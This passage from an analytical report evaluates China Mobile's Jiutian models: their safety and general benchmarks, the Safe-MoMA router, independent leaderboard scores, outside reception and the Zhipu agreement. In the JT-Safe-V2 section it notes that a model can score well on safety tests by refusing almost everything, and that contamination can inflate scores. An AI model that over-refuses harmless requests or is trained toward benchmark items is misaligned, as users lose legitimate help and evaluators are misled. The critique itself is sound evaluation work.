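| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.52 | 30.60 | 95.62 | 67.92 | 66.17 | 78.02 |

JT-Safe-35B ranks second of four models in the team's overall average. Its largest lead is in the Industry column, which is based entirely on CCR-Bench, a benchmark the Jiutian team made. Without that column, JT-Safe-35B falls to third, just behind DeepSeek-V3.1.

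*CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes 174 tasks with complicated instructions. Its industrial section has 40 tasks, all from the records of a medical service. The hard satisfaction rate measures how often a model meets every requirement of a task, while the soft rate gives credit for each requirement it meets. The Industry score is the average of these two rates.

Feng and colleagues don't specify which tasks they used. If they used the 40 medical ones, the rise in the hard rate from 26.2 to 31.7 percent between the two post-trained models is a difference of about two tasks. JT-Safe-35B would then be almost level with DeepSeek-R1, which scored 31.5 percent in Xue and colleagues' tests, and well behind Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scored 41.5 percent. Feng and colleagues don't include these two models in their comparison.

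A company can reasonably build a test for the work its customers do. But a lead on that test is weaker evidence than a lead on someone else's, because the company's developers know what scores well and may train on similar material, even unintentionally.

### JT-Safe-V2's results

The second paper has a much larger safety table, which compares JT-Safe-V2-35B with four rival models across 21 rows. JT-Safe-V2-35B ranks first alone on ten and ties for first on two. Many of the tests are too easy to separate the models. JT-Safe-V2-35B scores 99 or higher on nine of them, and all five models score at least 99.75 on CValues. Seven of its ten outright wins are by less than one point. Its largest lead is on ChineseSafetyQA, a test of safety knowledge, where it scores 97.76 and the next-best model scores 88.73. It also leads by about three points on Sweeval and SaladBench, which test for harmful content.

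Feng and colleagues sometimes describe their results as better than those in their table. They write that their model has the highest score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but in the table it scores 81.57 and Qwen3-235B scores 81.88.

The new table also omits XSTest, which the team used in the first paper. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, to catch models that refuse too much. The omission matters because a model can do well on many safety tests by refusing almost everything. JT-Safe-V2-35B's general scores show that it doesn't refuse everything, but they don't measure how it handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

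Feng and colleagues credit DWC for the strong safety results, but the table compares finished models that differ in many other ways. Their ablations mostly test knowledge. When they continued pre-training from the same checkpoint with and without labels, the labelled version did better on three knowledge tests. In fine-tuning, labels raised JT-Safe-V2-35B's TruthfulQA score by 4.9 points and its score on the Chinese factual test by 2.5, while the effect on three Qwen models was small or negative. The team concludes that labels work best when they match a model's earlier training. That may be right, but Gao and colleagues found that a model trained with labels can do worse when they are missing, which could also explain JT-Safe-V2-35B's gains.

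In the same experiment, JT-Safe-V2-35B scores 50.46 on the Chinese factual test, far below the first JT-Safe's 69.80. The test probably wasn't harder this time, because Qwen3-235B scores about the same in both papers, 81.08 and 82.60. The new figure may come from a model that had not finished post-training, but the team doesn't comment on the drop.

### General ability and work as an agent

JT-Safe-V2-35B beats the comparison scores on 19 of 25 general benchmarks. The table labels those scores only as "SOTA with Equivalent Parameters" (SOTA means state of the art). It doesn't name a model, and the scores may come from more than one.

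Some of the comparison scores are strangely low. The unnamed rival scores 65.27 on HellaSwag and 70.46 on PIQA, two tests of common sense, while Gao and colleagues report 66.7 and 74.3 for an ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters. The rival also scores 27.76 on GaokaoBench, which is based on China's college entrance exam, despite scoring 95.80 on a hard mathematics test. Differences in how the teams ran the tests could explain this. But JT-Safe-V2-35B's largest leads are on tests like these, and they deserve little weight until the team names the models and settings.

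The results on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over several steps, are mixed. JT-Safe-V2-35B leads 70.00 to 48.10 on τ²-Bench but trails 32.11 to 57.40 on SEAL and 63.11 to 84.50 on GAIA-text. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is important because they designed the model partly for agents in businesses.

### Safe-MoMA

The second paper also presents Safe-MoMA, a version of China Mobile's MoMA router. The team first looks for tasks on which models differ widely, since these reveal what each model can and can't do. It then trains an orchestrator, a program that decides whether to give a request to one model, one agent or a group of agents. The orchestrator learns from a reward:

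reward = task success − (weight × cost) − (weight × delay).

The formula has no separate term for safety, and the paper includes no safety test of the complete system. Feng and colleagues write that Safe-MoMA builds on JT-Safe-V2, but all six language models in their table of preferred choices come from other companies. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 handles difficult reasoning and GLM-5 handles long programs. The only China Mobile products in the table are two agents for music and video. A request could therefore pass through Safe-MoMA without reaching any model that the team trained for safety.

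The paper gives the cost saving over the largest model as 42 percent in the introduction and 31.46 percent in the results. It provides data only for the smaller figure. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had published the same table eight months earlier in *Towards Generalized Routing*, from a test of the original MoMA. That test predates JT-Safe-V2 and so did not include it. Cost fell from 14.65 to 10.04 units, while the average score rose from 68.6 to 70.1, a gain of about 2.2 percent, although both papers give 2.9.

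### What an outside replication would need

The experiments reasonably support the claim that adding DWC late in pre-training made one base model somewhat safer on most of the team's tests. They don't establish that pre-training data matter more than post-training, or that DWC would help other models as much.

The team released JT-Safe-V2-35B's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could repeat the safety tests, add XSTest and compare the model with named rivals under the same settings. These tests would measure the finished model's safety, but not how much of it comes from DWC.

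To answer that question, researchers would need the checkpoint from before the labels were added, the same documents with and without labels, and the full post-training recipe. They would then have to train a model on each version of the documents, give both models identical post-training, and repeat the experiment to measure chance variation. For the full-size model, one run of the DWC stage alone would take about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

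A smaller test, like the one in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), would take about a fiftieth as much computation per run. Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, keeping the data sources fixed and varying when safety measures began. They tested the models before and after post-training, and again after further training on harmless mathematics problems. They also checked whether the models refused ordinary requests.

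With ordinary text generation, Sam and colleagues often got the safest models by starting 20 to 60 percent of the way through pre-training. The Jiutian team introduced its labels at about 73 percent. The methods and model sizes differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the team started too late. A small replication could test an earlier start.

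## Leaderboard results and the response of outside observers

China Mobile often cites rankings when it publicises Jiutian. An outside ranking can be better evidence than a company's own experiments, but only if readers can find it and see who ran the test.

### Shanzhi's ranks in October 2024

When China Mobile announced Shanzhi, it claimed high places on four lists, according to 环球网. It also said its speech synthesis had come first in a competition at Interspeech, a speech research conference.

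| List | What it tests | Claimed rank | Who supplies the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 kinds of text problem that early language models found hard, such as tracking shuffled objects | 2nd | Developers publish their own scores |
| MME-P | Yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows | 2nd | Developers send scores to the maintainers |
| MVBench | Multiple-choice questions about short videos | 3rd | Developers upload their results |
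| VBench | The quality of generated video, on 16 measures such as smooth motion | 2nd | The VBench team or the developer, and the list records which |

The announcement doesn't give scores or name rivals. BBH doesn't have an official leaderboard, so second place depends on whose collection of published scores China Mobile used. Developers could also see the answers to the BBH, MME and MVBench questions, which makes it easy to train on them. The VBench rank could be the most reliable of the four if the VBench team scored the videos itself, but China Mobile didn't say who scored them. All four ranks are for a model that China Mobile has since replaced, on tests that the field has mostly stopped using.

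### The 35B model's second place

A bolder claim followed in July 2026, when The Star reported that Jiutian 35B ranked second globally among lightweight models on "international benchmark lists". A Chinese research firm, the Haibi Research Institute, repeated the claim in August and described the model as the language version of a release called JT4.0. Neither account names the list, which readers would need to check the claim. Both also omit the date of the ranking, the size limit for "lightweight" and the model in first place.

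Artificial Analysis is an obvious candidate because it has a page for JT-35B-Flash, which is probably the same model, but its categories don't fit the claim. Its "small" class covers only open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. It compares closed models like JT-35B-Flash with others at a similar price. LLMBase, which republishes Artificial Analysis' scores, has no overall score for JT-35B-Flash.

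The claim could be true but misleading if China Mobile counted only small models that, like JT-35B-Flash, answer directly without working through intermediate steps. Artificial Analysis compares such models only with one another. The strongest small models reason before answering, so second place in that group would not make Jiutian 35B the second-best small model in the world.

Even a correct rank from July would probably be out of date. In August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model was one point behind two Chinese models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Qwen 3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B now lead the small class, according to Artificial Analysis' *小型开放权重 AI 模型比较(4B-40B)*. On December 4, 2026, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has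 the same total size as Jiutian 35B (张, 2026, *AI进化速递丨中国电信发布星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview*).

### An uneven profile: JT-MINI

Independent scores are available for JT-MINI, a closed model from April 2026. It accepts up to 128,000 tokens and, like JT-35B-Flash, answers without reasoning first, according to Artificial Analysis' *JT-MINI*. China Mobile has not disclosed the model's size.

LLMBase's *JT-MINI* republishes seven test results and an overall index from Artificial Analysis. The best available comparison is with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which Artificial Analysis tested in the same spring. Their scores appear in Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)*, *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* and *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* (all 2026). Dataconomy omits the decimal point from the GPQA and HLE scores ("819%"), and the table restores it. All test scores are percentages.

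| Test | What the model has to do | JT-MINI | Qwen3.5 35B, direct | Qwen3.5 35B, reasoning | Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions with four options | 67.6 | 81.9 | 84.5 | 80.6 |
| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Answer very hard expert questions in many subjects | 6.6 | 12.8 | 19.7 | 13.3 |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific research | 27.2 | 29.3 | 37.7 | 27.5 |
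| LCR | Reason across long documents | 11.7 | 55.3 | 62.7 | 59.0 |
| IFBench | Follow precise, unusual instructions | 36.7 | 44.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (Tau2) | Solve a phone customer's problem | 93.0 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete tasks through a computer's command line | 18.2 | 10.6 | 26.5 | 24.2 |
| Overall index | | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 32.4 |

JT-MINI beats the direct-answering Qwen model on the two tests that involve acting over many steps and loses on the other five. Its best result is 93.0 percent on τ²-Bench Telecom, which covers China Mobile's own line of business. In this test, a simulated customer reports a fault, such as mobile data that has stopped working, and the model has to look up the account, follow the company's rules and talk the customer through changing the phone's settings.

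China Mobile has been building customer-service models since 2023, so it may have made JT-MINI good at customer service. Or it may have trained the model on tasks very similar to the test's, in which case the skill might not carry over to real callers. The full τ²-Bench also has airline and retail sections, and much lower scores on those would suggest that the company prepared the model narrowly for telecom. JT-Safe-V2-35B scored only 70 on τ²-Bench in the company's own paper, though that figure may cover more than telecom.

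The telecom test is also far easier than HLE, so JT-MINI's 93 is less exceptional than it looks beside its 6.6 on HLE. Even the Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scores 86.8 on the telecom test. JT-MINI leads the direct-answering Qwen model by about eight of the 114 tasks in that test, and by about three of the 44 tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard.

JT-MINI is weakest on LCR, where each question comes with around 100,000 tokens of documents. The documents just fit within the model's input limit, but it answers only about one question in nine correctly, while Qwen3.5 35B answers more than half. One possible reason is that the Jiutian team trained JT-MINI, like its 2025 base model, only on much shorter sequences. The advertised input limit is therefore a poor guide to how well the model can read long contracts or case files.

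JT-MINI could be much smaller or larger than the Qwen models, so these comparisons are not strictly like-for-like. The reasoning versions also have the advantage of generating extra tokens, which cost money. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that each of the four Qwen3.5 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters produced over 230 million tokens during testing. A model that answers directly would normally need far fewer.

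Opper AI's *JT-MINI* gives nearly the same test results but an overall index of 18.8 instead of 25.4. It probably uses a later version of the index. Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models improve, so an index score is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from.

### Two verdicts on JT-4.1 Flash

Artificial Analysis rates two versions of the larger JT-4.1 Flash differently. It gives the July 2026 model 34 points, against a median of 12 for comparable models, and places it among the leaders. The November release scored 19 against a median of 31 and was rated "below average", according to Artificial Analysis' *JT-4.1 Flash 236B A21B*.

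The tests changed, and the comparison group seems to have changed too, so this doesn't mean that the model got worse. Harder tests alone would have lowered the median, but it more than doubled. Artificial Analysis groups closed models by price, and China Mobile has no public price for this one, so in July it may have been grouped with the very cheapest models. If so, "among the leaders" would be weak praise, because it would compare the model only with those.

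The November score is the better guide to Jiutian's current standing. The current index combines nine tests, most of them long tasks such as operating business software, fixing code in real projects or running scientific analyses. Agent tasks were already a weakness in the Jiutian team's own results for JT-Safe-V2-35B. Inkling 2 Mini, a small open model from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20 in the same month, according to Artificial Analysis. JT-4.1 Flash also produced 143 million tokens during the tests, about 1.8 times the median, so it would be slow or expensive to run for its level of ability.

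JT-4.1 Flash has no public API, so Artificial Analysis couldn't report its speed or cost, and other testers can't easily repeat its tests. China Mobile presumably gave Artificial Analysis private access, and it deserves some credit for doing so because it couldn't control the result.

### Arena and SuperCLUE

Two other well-known rankings provide little information about Jiutian. One is Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena's general list in the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, at 22nd. Any Jiutian model on that list therefore ranked lower.

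SuperCLUE tests general ability in Chinese, which should suit a Chinese state company better. It treats models within one point of each other as equal. *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (快科技, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 tied for first among Chinese models in the November round, with 61 to 62 points. Jiutian was not in the leading group.

These results rule out a top ranking for Jiutian, but they don't show how low it would rank. China Mobile sells mainly to government offices and state firms, so it has less reason than Alibaba or Moonshot AI to seek public votes on leaderboards.

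### The Haibi comparison

Haibi's August 2026 article, *中国移动九天、中国电信星辰、中国联通元景、中国电科观澜，谁撑得起“央企AI国家队”的金字招牌？*, compares Jiutian with the models of three other state firms: China Telecom, China Unicom and the electronics group CETC. Haibi argues that ordinary leaderboards don't cover what state buyers ask about, such as whether a model runs on Chinese chips and keeps data under the customer's control. This is reasonable, because a hospital or ministry that has to use domestic hardware isn't allowed to install a model that needs foreign chips, however well it scores.

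Haibi worked with experts from universities and a state research academy to set six criteria. Technology counts for 26 percent, product range for 22, security for 18, service for 14, brand for 12 and value for 8. Haibi gave China Mobile and China Telecom 4.5 points each for brand, China Unicom 4.0 and CETC 3.5. China Mobile and China Telecom also got 4.5 each for product range, and the other two got 4.0 each.

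Much of Haibi's scoring measures a supplier's position more than the quality of its models. The brand score depends partly on recognition by the regulator SASAC, and benchmark results are only one of four parts of the technology score. Haibi also relies heavily on the companies' own claims. Its assessment of China Mobile's brand repeats the 35B model's second place, although it marks CETC down because no independent body has verified CETC's base model.

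The article is also inconsistent about how many outside organisations use Jiutian. According to the introduction, more than 200 use general models "such as" Jiutian and China Telecom's Xingchen. According to the section on brands, Jiutian alone has more than 200 such users. The scores warrant caution because of this inconsistency and because it is unclear who paid for the comparison.

Haibi describes safety as Jiutian's main distinction. This praise has some basis, since the Jiutian team has published more on safety than on most other subjects. But Haibi also says that Jiutian is safe from the moment of installation and that customers don't need to build elaborate safeguards, which goes much further than the team's experiments support.

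### Academic and press reception

*通信大模型*, a review of AI models for telecommunications by Ni, Qin and colleagues, presented Jiutian as a successful case alongside the models of China Telecom and China Unicom. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, see promise in such models for managing networks, planning data transmission and improving service. They also list unsolved problems with telecom models in general, including privacy, reliability in unfamiliar situations and the speed that a live network demands. The review appeared in January 2025, before the release of any JT model that has an independent score.

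There is little other independent commentary, and most press coverage repeats what China Mobile said at its own events. The Star's story on the July forum, for example, came from the state-owned China Daily. Detailed assessments by AI researchers, in China or abroad, are hard to find.

Limited access partly explains why JT-4.1 Flash has drawn so little outside comment. Willison could try Qwen 3.8 27B, which he called "truly astonishing", because anyone can download it, which isn't true of JT-4.1 Flash. But JT-Math-8B has been open since 2025 and hasn't attracted much comment either. Developers who want a small open model already have Qwen, and a specialised model from a phone company has to be clearly better at something for them to switch.

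### The agreement with Zhipu

In November 2026 China Mobile signed a cooperation agreement with Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, one of China's leading model developers. China Mobile will add Zhipu's GLM models to its cloud model service, so customers can use them without running their own servers, according to 东方财富网's *智谱GLM模型将接入中国移动云MaaS平台* (2026). The agreement gives Zhipu computing power and a route to China Mobile's government and business customers, while China Mobile gets a popular family of models to sell. 东方财富网's *中国移动与智谱（Z.ai）正式签署合作协议* (2026) reported that the agreement also covers Chinese computing hardware, but neither report gives a price or states whether the arrangement is exclusive.

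Some evidence supports reading this as an admission that Jiutian isn't good enough. GLM 5.3 ranked 30th on Arena's general list in the week that IT之家 covered, higher than any known ranking for a Jiutian model. China Mobile's own researchers also preferred GLM-5 and other outside language models for Safe-MoMA.

But cloud companies, even those with strong models of their own, routinely sell competitors' models. ByteDance, maker of the Doubao models, added Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek to its Doubao work product the same month, according to a headline in the news series that 张 edits. China Mobile had launched a confidential model service with ByteDance's cloud business in May, and MoMA already carried many outside models. The Zhipu agreement continues that policy, and China Mobile would have had good reason to sign it even if Jiutian were much better.

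The agreement is therefore poor evidence about Jiutian's quality. The test scores already show that customers with demanding work would want other models. It would be far more useful to know how often MoMA's customers choose Jiutian when GLM is available at a similar price, and which models China Mobile uses for its own customer service and network operations.
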